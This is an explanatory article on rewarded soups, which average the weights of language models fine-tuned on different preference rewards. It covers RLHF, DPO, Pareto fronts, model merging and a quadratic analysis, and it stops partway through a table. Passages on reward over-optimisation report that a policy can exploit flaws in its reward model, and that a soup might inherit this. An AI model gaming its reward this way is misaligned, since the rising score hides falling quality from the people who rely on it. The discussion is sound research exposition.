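# Rewarded Soups: Averaging Language Models Trained on Different Human Preferences

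## Preference training, competing rewards and the averaging of network weights

A rewarded soup is a neural network made by averaging the weights of several other networks. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what a network outputs, and a large language model has billions of them. Each of the averaged networks started as the same model and was then trained separately on a different measure of quality. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Rewarded soups* as a way to serve people who want different things from one model. A developer with one copy trained to be helpful and another trained to avoid harm can blend them seventy to thirty, and change the ratio later without more training. The method combines two techniques that developed separately, training language models on human preferences and averaging network weights.

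### Training on human preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and therefore to each possible response to a prompt. A model viewed this way is called a policy. Pre-training on large amounts of text makes the policy fluent and well informed, but does not reliably make it do what a user asks. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes as the standard pipeline.

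First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The result of this step is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which is easier than writing an ideal response from scratch. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give each response a score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

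$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these expected percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary.

In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

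The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised policies against the first and scored them with the second. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that the first gave higher scores than the second, so part of the apparent improvement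 was specific to the first model. This is reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls.

Reinforcement learning on a large model is costly and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without it, and without a separate reward model. They began from a known result. For any reward, the policy that maximises the objective is

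$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is the reference policy with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which is expensive to estimate, cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy itself. Let $s(y)$ stand for the value of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at response $y$, which is the reward that the policy implies once the $Z(x)$ term is gone. With $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss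 is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in ordinary supervised training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty remains implicitly in the ratios to the reference policy. With DPO, a rewarded soup needs only a separate dataset of comparisons for each value, not a separate reward model.

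Either route can use the low-rank adapters that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Training freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The developer can add the correction into $W_0$ afterwards, so the model runs no slower. On GPT-3, storing only the correction shrank the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

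### Why one reward is not enough

The objective has a single reward $r$, so somebody has to decide what it measures, but the people who supply the comparisons often disagree. The contractors who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions. In their conference slides, Ramé and colleagues report agreement between labellers of only about 65%. Some of this disagreement must be noise, such as near-ties and lapses of attention, but a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons cannot separate noise from real differences in values.

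Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general. They found that contractors who had contributed no training data liked the resulting models about as much as those who had. This is mildly reassuring, though the new contractors came from the same vendors as the original ones.

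One person can also want things that conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes a training method that collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The more complete and better organised of two responses was judged more helpful but less harmless. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same conflict, and prioritised helpfulness in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

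Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when they gathered separate comparisons for each. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. This may be partly due to how they collected the data. On the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations contain a lot of bad behaviour and little good. Reward models trained on both datasets learned to judge both qualities, and larger models did so more easily.

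More recent evidence is less encouraging. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used Anthropic's data to train 54 reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. On one set of prompts that should be answered, not refused, the harmlessness-only models scored the correct response higher just 5.8% of the time. The mixed models often did worse than the specialists, which were trained on one goal. When at least one specialist judged correctly, the mixed models also did so 57% of the time on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This is a strict measure, because if two specialists always disagree, one of them is right on every two-way comparison, and a mixed model would have to be almost perfect to match them. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and the trend that Bai and colleagues reported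 suggests that the conflict is milder in large ones.

Completeness and factuality can also compete in summaries, and Ramé and colleagues use a separate reward for each. Even simple word-matching metrics can conflict. A shorter image caption can score higher on BLEU, which measures the share of the caption's words that appear in human-written captions, but lower on ROUGE, which measures the share of the human-written text that appears in the caption.

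### Pareto fronts and the cost of mixed-reward training

When rewards conflict there is usually no best model, only a set of reasonable ones. Take three invented models, scored from 0 to 1 on two rewards:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | No, B is better on both |

The Pareto front is the set of attainable models for which no other attainable model scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. The choice between two models on the front depends on what the user cares about, while a model off the front is a poor choice for anyone who cares only about these rewards. For real networks the true front is unknown, because a better algorithm or better data might always push it outwards. Ramé and colleagues therefore define the front over the models that a given training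 procedure can produce, and call a model on that front Pareto-optimal.

Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number, measured against a fixed point. One convention takes a bad point, here (0, 0), and measures the area between it and the front. Model A covers a rectangle of area 0.27 and model B one of 0.48. These overlap by 0.18, so the total is 0.57, and higher is better. Model C adds nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle. Another convention takes an ideal point, here (1, 1), and measures the area the front does not cover. The same models score 0.43, and lower is better. Ramé and colleagues use the second convention and many other papers use the first, so a reader has to check the direction before comparing figures. The figures also depend on the scale of the rewards and the choice of fixed point, so comparisons across papers are unreliable even when the direction matches.

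The obvious way to trace a Pareto front is mixed-reward training. The developer picks a preference weight $\mu_i$ for each reward $R_i$, trains a policy on the sum $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$, and repeats the whole run for every other trade-off of interest. This is called multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), or MORLHF when the rewards come from human feedback. It is the natural baseline for methods that use less compute, because each run directly optimizes the trade-off in question.

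Mixed-reward training needs many runs to cover the range of preferences. If the reward weights vary in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 runs, three need 66, four need 286 and five need 1,001. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but may miss what a user wants, because small changes in preference can lead to quite different policies. A rewarded soup needs one run per reward. Mixed-reward training also requires the developer to choose the reward weights before seeing their effects, and Ramé and colleagues object that this leaves engineers to make a decision about values.

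### Averaging weights before 2023

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out when two trained networks can be averaged without a large rise in error. They made two copies of an image classifier, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error of networks along the straight line between the two results. When the copies separated at random initialisation, the error in the middle rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. When they separated a little later, the rise disappeared. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, a small network, while the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. They named this property linear mode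 connectivity, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023). They counted two networks as connected if the highest error on the line was no more than two percentage points above the mean error of the endpoints. Work on rewarded soups applies a similar criterion to every reward, under which a model on the line should score at least as well as the interpolation of the endpoints' scores.

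Fine-tuned models are good candidates for averaging because they share all of their pre-training. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the many versions of a model that developers produce while searching for good training settings, instead of keeping only the best. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, 72 times on the ImageNet classification task, varying the learning rate, data augmentation and other settings. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, and a plain average of all 72 reached 79.97%. A "greedy" soup, which starts from the best model and adds another only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.03%. The gain was larger on five test sets of unusual images, where average accuracy rose from 47.83% to 50.75%. Running many models and combining their outputs did slightly better still on ImageNet, but took several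 times as much compute to run. On text classification the improvements were smaller, and sometimes zero.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, went on to combine models trained for different tasks. They subtracted the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned weights and called the difference a task vector. Adding two task vectors to the pre-trained model gave one network that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate image classifiers. With all eight of their tasks, the average fell to 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted that task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency.

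A weighted average is a special case of this arithmetic. If the coefficients sum to one, averaging fine-tuned models is the same as scaling their task vectors by those coefficients and adding the results to the model they all started from. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that addition is now the most widely used operation on task vectors, but notes that the vectors can interact in ways that a linear account does not predict.

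Rewarded soups are named after model soups, which average models trained on the same objective with different training settings. That averaging, usually in equal proportions, is meant to reduce the effect of chance differences between runs and produce one better model. Rewarded soups instead average models trained with the same settings on different objectives, and the user can vary the proportions to choose a trade-off between those objectives. When Ramé and colleagues tried model soups on image captioning, averaging runs trained on the same reward did not make up for having trained on the wrong one. A developer can also combine the two methods by averaging over both settings and rewards.

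## How a rewarded soup is made, and what the first experiments found

### The recipe

The first step is to train one expert for each reward $R_1, \dots, R_N$. In their language experiments, Ramé and colleagues did this by copying the reference policy and training each copy by reinforcement learning on a single reward. The runs are independent, so they can happen at the same time on different machines. A developer who later wants to add a reward can train one more expert without retraining the others.

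The second step is to average the experts' weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1.$$

The formula applies separately to every number in the network. If some weight is 0.20 in the helpfulness expert and 0.30 in the harmlessness expert, a soup with merging coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 has 0.23 in that place. With low-rank adapters there is less to average. The frozen matrix $W_0$ is identical in all experts, so

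$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(W_0 + B_iA_i) = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,B_iA_i,$$

and only the corrections need combining. (This averages the products $B_iA_i$. Averaging the $B_i$ and the $A_i$ separately and then multiplying gives a different matrix.)

The next step is to choose the merging coefficients $\lambda_i$. For a user whose own reward is $\hat R$, Ramé and colleagues propose sampling many sets of coefficients, building the soup for each, running it on validation samples, and keeping the soup that scores best under $\hat R$. This involves generating and scoring responses but no training. If the user can state preference weights $\mu_i$ directly, a shortcut is to set $\lambda_i = \mu_i$. Both methods came close to the best available soup in their captioning experiment. The shortcut matters in practice because the search needs some way to score outputs as the user would, and a real person might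 not have the patience to rate samples from a dozen soups.

Once the coefficients are fixed, the experts are no longer needed. The soup has the same architecture and size as any one of them, and takes the same amount of compute to run. A service that offers many trade-offs still has to build a set of merged weights for each one, though this takes only arithmetic.

### Two working hypotheses

The recipe does not guarantee that the averaged network will perform well. Ramé and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses and test them by experiment. In both, $R_k(\theta)$ is the average score that a model with weights $\theta$ gets under reward $R_k$.

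Working Hypothesis 1 is linear mode connectivity, extended from one measure of performance to several. For all merging coefficients and every reward $k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i).$$

On every reward, the soup must score at least as high as the average of the experts' scores, weighted the same way as the soup. If the helpfulness expert scores 0.9 on helpfulness and the harmlessness expert scores 0.5, a soup that weights them equally should score at least 0.7. On a graph with one reward on each axis, the soups then lie on or above the straight line between the two experts.

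This is a fairly modest requirement. A service could reach exactly 0.7 without averaging, by keeping both experts and flipping a coin to decide which one answers each prompt. Hypothesis 1 amounts to the claim that averaging the weights is no worse than flipping the coin. Averaging also requires keeping only one network in memory instead of two.

Working Hypothesis 2 is much stronger. It holds that the set of all soups,

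$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\},$$

is a Pareto coverage set for the rewards. This means that for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some soup achieves that combination. The front here includes models trained on mixtures of the rewards.

Hypothesis 1 can hold while Hypothesis 2 fails. Suppose each of the two experts above scores 0.9 on its own reward and 0.5 on the other, and the equal soup scores 0.75 on both. The soup is then above the straight line between the experts, which gives 0.7 on both rewards at its midpoint, so it is consistent with Hypothesis 1. But if a mixed-reward run reaches 0.8 on both, the soup is not on the Pareto front and Hypothesis 2 is false.

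To test Hypothesis 2, Ramé and colleagues compare the soups with models trained on a mix of the rewards, keeping everything else constant. A mixed-reward model that beats every soup on both rewards counts directly against Hypothesis 2. A tie is weaker evidence for it, because the mixed-reward model may also fall short of the Pareto front. They also prove that the hypotheses approximately hold, but only for a simplified setting where each reward is a quadratic function of the weights.

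### Lemma 1 and linear preferences

If Hypothesis 2 is true, a soup can serve a wide range of users. Lemma 1 makes this precise. Suppose Hypothesis 2 holds and the user's reward is a linear mix of the trained rewards,

$$\hat R = \sum_i \hat\mu_i R_i, \qquad \hat\mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \hat\mu_i = 1.$$

Then there are merging coefficients for which the soup is optimal for $\hat R$, meaning that no attainable model scores higher.

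To prove this, let $\theta^*$ be the attainable model with the highest $\hat R$. If another model beat $\theta^*$ on one reward and matched it on the rest, its weighted sum would be higher, which contradicts the choice of $\theta^*$. So $\theta^*$ is on the Pareto front. (If the user gives some reward zero weight, several models may tie for the highest $\hat R$, and one of them is on the front.) By Hypothesis 2, some soup has the same score as $\theta^*$ on every reward, and therefore the same $\hat R$.

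The lemma follows almost directly from its hypothesis, so it is only as reliable as that hypothesis. It shows that good coefficients exist but does not identify them. In particular, it does not imply that $\lambda_i = \hat\mu_i$ is the best choice.

Linearity matters because the hypotheses concern average scores. When $\hat R$ is a weighted sum, its average over many responses depends only on the averages of the trained rewards. This isn't true of other preferences, such as those of a user who judges each response by the lower of its two scores. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on both rewards every time, while another alternates between responses that score 1 and 0 and responses that score 0 and 1. Both models average 0.5 on each reward, but the user's average is 0.5 for the first and zero for the second. Someone who will not tolerate a single dangerous answer, however helpful the others are,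 has a preference of this kind.

A user may also care about something that none of the rewards measures, such as humour. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that linear mixes of rewards cannot represent all human preferences, although their soups also improved on some captioning metrics that were not linear mixes of those used in training.

### The language experiments

The language model was LLaMA-7B, with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Ramé and colleagues trained the experts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and used low-rank adapters to save memory. The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, was 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for everything else. Each response had a maximum length drawn at random between 16 and 32 tokens, about one sentence.

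The experiments covered five tasks: summarising Reuters news, summarising Reddit posts, answering technical questions from Stack Exchange, writing movie reviews, and acting as a helpful assistant. Each task used two publicly available reward models. For both kinds of summary, one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. In the other three tasks, the reward models all scored roughly the same thing, whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. These three tasks are therefore a better test of whether a soup can combine two imperfect measures of one quality than of whether it can combine two values. The assistant's prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but no expert model was trained on harmlessness alone.

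In every task the soups scored above the straight line between the experts, as Hypothesis 1 requires, and their curve passed through the point that mixed-reward training reached with equal weights. For the two summary tasks Ramé and colleagues also trained on several other reward weightings, so they could compare whole fronts. They did the same for image captioning, with BLEU-1 (the version of BLEU that counts matching single words) and ROUGE as the rewards. The hypervolumes are as follows, and lower is better:

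| Task | Rewarded soups | Mixed-reward training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captioning | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The soups left about 8% more area uncovered on news summaries and about 1% less on Reddit, and captioning was a tie. Ramé and colleagues give a single figure for each front, so it is hard to tell whether the Reddit difference is more than chance. The results support the claim that soups come close to mixed-reward training, but they don't show that soups are Pareto-optimal, and the news result is evidence against that.

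The trade-off is visible in a set of sample summaries of an article about vigilante mobs in Malawi who attacked suspected vampires. The completeness expert wrote a long sentence about the killings and the no-go zones that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared, and ran out of tokens before finishing it. The factuality expert wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The soups in between stayed grammatical and mostly became shorter as the factuality coefficient rose. In this example, the soups seem to trade completeness for factuality by saying less, which leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

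Ramé and colleagues also measured the summaries' perplexity, which is low when another language model can predict the text well but doesn't show whether the text is accurate. The soups' perplexity lay between the experts' values, so averaging had not made the summaries less fluent.

"Rewarded Soups" also reports that equally averaging the weights of four assistant experts, each trained on a different reward model, produced a model that traded off all four scores. This experiment tested only one set of coefficients, so it is evidence that four experts can be averaged, but not that the whole range of mixtures works.

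### Captions, images and movement

Captioning allowed closer tests because its rewards are quick to compute, using formulas that compare a caption with human-written ones. Ramé and colleagues trained two experts for each of two rewards, with different random seeds, and Hypothesis 1 held for every pairing. The average of five experts, each trained on a different standard metric, scored higher than the starting network on every metric except the one that the network's developers had already optimised.

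Another captioning test showed a limit of Hypothesis 2. When Ramé and colleagues averaged each expert with a model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards, the front moved outwards, which would have been impossible if the original soups had already covered the Pareto front. They suggest that the two experts may be too far apart for a single straight line between them to work perfectly, and that a model in the middle shortens the gaps. A developer who can do a few more training runs than there are rewards could train some models on mixed rewards and average neighbouring models.

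Ramé and colleagues also fine-tuned a 2.2-billion-parameter image generator on two measures of beauty, one based on photographs and the other on a mix of real-life and manga images. The soups beat mixed-reward training, and with a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 on the second expert, they beat the first expert on its own reward. In visual grounding, where a model draws a box around the object that a text describes, the experts specialised in small, medium or large objects. Training for small objects made the model worse on large ones, and an equal average of all three experts only recovered the starting network's performance. Mixed-reward training did no better, so the soup gave control over which objects to favour but no overall gain. In the last task, a simulated humanoid learned to run, with one expert rewarded for speed alone and the other for speed minus a penalty on the size of its movements.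 The soups scored above the straight line between the two experts' results, but mixed-reward training with equal weights did slightly better.

### How many trainings a soup saves

To find out how many trainings a soup of two rewards saves, Ramé and colleagues imagined a population of users whose preference weight $\hat\mu$ on the second reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each user's reward is

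$$\hat R_{\hat\mu} = (1-\hat\mu)\,R_1 + \hat\mu\,R_2.$$

*Rewarded Soups* compares the average user's reward under two methods. In the first, each user gets the best of 11 soups, with $\lambda = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$. In the second, each user gets the best of $M$ mixed-reward models, which are picked at random from 11 models whose reward weights vary in the same steps. Mixed-reward training matched the soups only when $M$ was much larger than two, the number of training runs needed to make the soups.

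Choosing the mixed-reward models at random slightly favours the soups when $M$ is small, because a random draw of three sometimes picks neighbours, whereas an engineer limited to three runs would spread them out. The basic advantage doesn't depend on this, though. The mixed-reward models with weights of 0 and 1 are the two experts, and averaging adds everything in between with only some arithmetic and evaluation. As the number of rewards rises, the possible mixtures multiply equally fast for both methods, but each one requires only an evaluation for a soup, instead of a training run. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two methods by the number of models that each has to train.

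The saving disappears if the developer wants only one trade-off and knows it in advance, because one mixed-reward run is then enough, while a soup of $N$ rewards needs $N$ runs. In a related setting, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained five experts in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use, with rewards that a program can check. One joint run on a mixture of all the training data took about 0.6 times as much compute as training the five experts. Merging the trained experts took only minutes more.

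Merging and joint training produced models of similar quality in that comparison. With four billion parameters, the merged model averaged 63.7 across eight benchmarks and the jointly trained model 62.3. With eight billion, the jointly trained model led by 54.6 to 53.7. These averages obscure a large loss on one test of instruction following, where the smaller model's expert scored 49.0, the merged model 41.0 and the jointly trained model 39.8. The results bear on rewarded soups only indirectly, because Wu and colleagues added the experts' task vectors, each multiplied by 0.6, instead of taking a weighted average, and their experts differed in subject matter rather than values.

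In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) also found no significant difference between merging and joint training. The experts were two versions of an eight-billion-parameter agent, trained on easier and harder tasks in simulated apps, and the merging methods behaved almost like plain averaging. But the test could easily have missed a real difference, because it had only 168 tasks and the trained models completed between 12% and 16% of them.

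### Training for longer

Longer training can move experts further from their common starting point, which might make Hypothesis 1 fail. Ramé and colleagues checked this by doubling the training length, from two passes over the data to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captioning. They plotted the soups' front at several points during training, and it remained good at each. They concluded that linear mode connectivity requires only a shared pre-trained starting point.

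Researchers widely agree that the shared start is important. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* calls it the single most important factor for connectivity in language models. It is less clear whether a shared start is sufficient, because even the doubled training run was fairly short, and in the summary task the KL penalty discouraged the experts from moving far from where they started.

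Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested a much wider range of training lengths and found that plain, equal-weight averaging did badly when the experts had trained for too long. They fine-tuned models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters in five domains. For each expert, they found the number of training steps that gave the lowest loss on held-out data, then saved versions trained for between a quarter and five times that number. Averaging worked best when the experts had trained for a quarter to three quarters of the optimum. At five times the optimum, average accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points. The loss barrier between pairs of experts also grew steadily with training, but stayed moderate. This barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between two experts' weights, minus the average loss at its ends.

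These experts learned by imitating examples, without a reward or a KL penalty, and had clearly overfitted by the end, so the two studies are compatible. A developer who trains experts for unusually long should still measure the soup at several stages, because a shared starting point was not enough to keep these averages from degrading.

### What scale, length and scoring left open

The 2023 experiments cover an unusual variety of tasks, but the language models in them were small and wrote very little. GPT-3, which Ouyang and colleagues trained on human feedback in 2022, is 25 times as large as LLaMA-7B. The 32-token limit excludes most of what people now use language models for. An answer of several paragraphs can contradict itself, drift from the question, or start well and end with something harmful, and an early mistake affects all the text that follows. One-sentence summaries show little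 about whether averaging makes these problems more likely.

A more serious weakness is that the language experiments scored the soups on new prompts but with the same reward models that had trained the experts. If an expert had learned to exploit a flaw in its reward model, a soup could inherit that behavior and score highly for it. Human ratings would have helped to detect this, as would the split-data test that Bai and colleagues used, which used a second reward model that had played no part in training. The hypervolumes for summaries show that averaging preserves the reward models' scores, but not how much of the underlying quality it preserves. Captioning and visual grounding are less exposed to this problem because their rewards compare the output with human captions or with the correct box.

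In later work, *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a 32-billion-parameter coding model on six versions of one reward. The loosest version accepted any program that passed tests with small inputs, and the strictest required programs to pass every test. On hard problems, looser rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, while stricter rewards led to more wrong answers. Averages of just two of the trained models reproduced this trade-off, which otherwise required the full set of training runs. This saved considerable computing time, since each run took about 44 hours on 256 processors in one setting.

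The sequences in these experiments could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 61,440 when the model worked in a terminal. Zheng and colleagues scored every model by running its programs against all the tests in a separate benchmark. They found the same pattern with a seven-billion-parameter model. Averaging can therefore work at a larger scale, with much longer outputs, and when judged by a measure that was not used to train the experts. However, the rewards were stricter and looser versions of the same automatic test, so a program that passed the strictest version also passed all the others. Human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness are not nested in this way, since a response can do very well on one and fail completely on the other.

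## Why averaged weights work, and how much they can lose

In the experiments, averaged models often behave like compromises between the original experts. Ramé and colleagues give two partial explanations. In the first, they treat each reward as a smooth hill with its expert at the top, and work out where the best model for a mixture of rewards lies. In the second, they show that averaging the weights of similar networks is nearly the same as averaging their outputs. Both explanations assume that the experts' weights are close together, which is usually true of models fine-tuned from one starting point.

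### Rewards with equal curvature in every direction

Close to the top, almost any smooth hill looks like an upside-down bowl, which is a quadratic function. In the simplest version of the argument, each reward falls with the squared distance from its expert:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i\,\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2 .$$

The positive number $\eta_i$ is the curvature, which sets how fast the reward falls. The formula assumes that training has found the best weights for each reward, and it is realistic only while the weights stay in a small neighbourhood.

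An upside-down bowl is concave, so its height at an average of several points is at least the average of its heights at those points. This is the inequality in Hypothesis 1.

Lemma 2 goes further. To find the best model for a user with preference weights $\mu_i$, set the gradient of $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$ to zero:

$$\sum_i \mu_i\eta_i\,(\hat\theta-\theta_i) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i\eta_i}.$$

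The solution is a weighted average of the experts, with merging coefficients $\lambda_i$ proportional to $\mu_i\eta_i$. Under these assumptions, the best possible model for any linear mix of rewards is therefore such an average, or soup.

The coefficients match the preference weights only if the two rewards have equal curvature. Suppose the second reward falls four times as fast as the first. A user who cares equally about both should then get a soup with 80% of the second expert, because moving away from that expert reduces reward more.

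### One coefficient for every weight

In a real network, a particular weight may matter a great deal for one reward and hardly at all for another. Lemma 3 allows for this by giving each weight $j$ its own curvature $\eta_i^j$ under each of two rewards. Let $\mu$ be the user's preference weight on the second reward and $1-\mu$ the preference weight on the first. The calculation behind Lemma 2 now applies to each weight separately. The best value of weight $j$ is a blend of the two experts' values, and the ideal coefficient on the second expert is

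$$\hat\lambda^j = \frac{\mu\,\eta_2^j}{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1^j+\mu\,\eta_2^j}.$$

A soup cannot follow this recipe, because it uses a single $\lambda$ for every weight. Compared with the best model, it falls short by

$$\sum_j p_j\,(\lambda-\hat\lambda^j)^2, \qquad p_j = \big((1-\mu)\,\eta_1^j+\mu\,\eta_2^j\big)\,(\theta_1^j-\theta_2^j)^2 .$$

The best single $\lambda$ is the average of the ideal coefficients, weighted by $p_j$. The remaining loss is the weighted variance of those coefficients, multiplied by the sum of the $p_j$. Averaging therefore loses a lot of reward when the ideal coefficients vary widely among weights that affect the reward and differ between the experts.

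Lemma 3 turns this into a bound that needs only three numbers. $M$ is the largest ratio, in either direction, between the two curvatures of any one weight. $\Delta_1 = R_1(\theta_1)-R_1(\theta_2)$ is the first expert's advantage on its own reward, and $\Delta_2$ is the second expert's advantage on the second reward. The gap between the best model and the best soup is at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2\,(M\Delta_1-\Delta_2)(M\Delta_2-\Delta_1)}{\big(\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2+M\big)\big((1-\mu)\Delta_1+\mu\Delta_2\big)} .$$

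The proof uses the fact that $M$ confines every ideal coefficient to an interval. The Bhatia–Davis inequality gives an upper bound on the variance of any quantity that stays within an interval and has a known average.

To get a feeling for the sizes, suppose that each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and that the user cares equally about both. The best soup then scores 0.75, and the bound limits how much better any other model could be:

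| Largest curvature ratio $M$ | Best soup | Highest score the bound allows for any model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The last row is uninformative because 1 is the maximum of both rewards, so no model could exceed it. This is a problem for the bound in practice because $M$ depends on the most extreme weight in the network, and some of the billions of weights probably affect one reward and barely affect the other. The actual loss depends on the variance across all the weights, so it may be small even when the bound is close to useless.

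The extreme case shows how much reward a developer can lose by using a single coefficient for every weight. If the two rewards depended on entirely different weights, a developer could copy each weight from the expert whose reward depends on it and score 1 on both. An equal soup moves each weight only halfway to that expert's value, but it keeps three quarters of the benefit because halving the distance from a quadratic's peak cuts the loss to a quarter.

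Ramé and colleagues point out that a separate coefficient for each weight would remove this loss, but that the curvatures are difficult to estimate in a network with billions of weights. They also expect $M$ to grow as the rewards become more different, which would weaken the guarantee for conflicting human values. The lemma requires both rewards to curve along the same axes. If they don't, the best value of a weight can lie outside the range between the two experts' values, so no weighted average of those values can reach it.

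### A worked example with two weights

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the problem with a model that has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2 .$$

The experts are at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the user cares equally about both rewards. Setting the gradient of the average reward to zero gives $x=2$ and $y=-0.6$. A soup with coefficient $\lambda$ on the second expert is at $(1+2\lambda,\,1-2\lambda)$, and its average reward is

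$$-4\lambda^2-10(1-\lambda)^2,$$

which is highest at $\lambda = 5/7$. The candidates compare as follows:

| Model | $(x, y)$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
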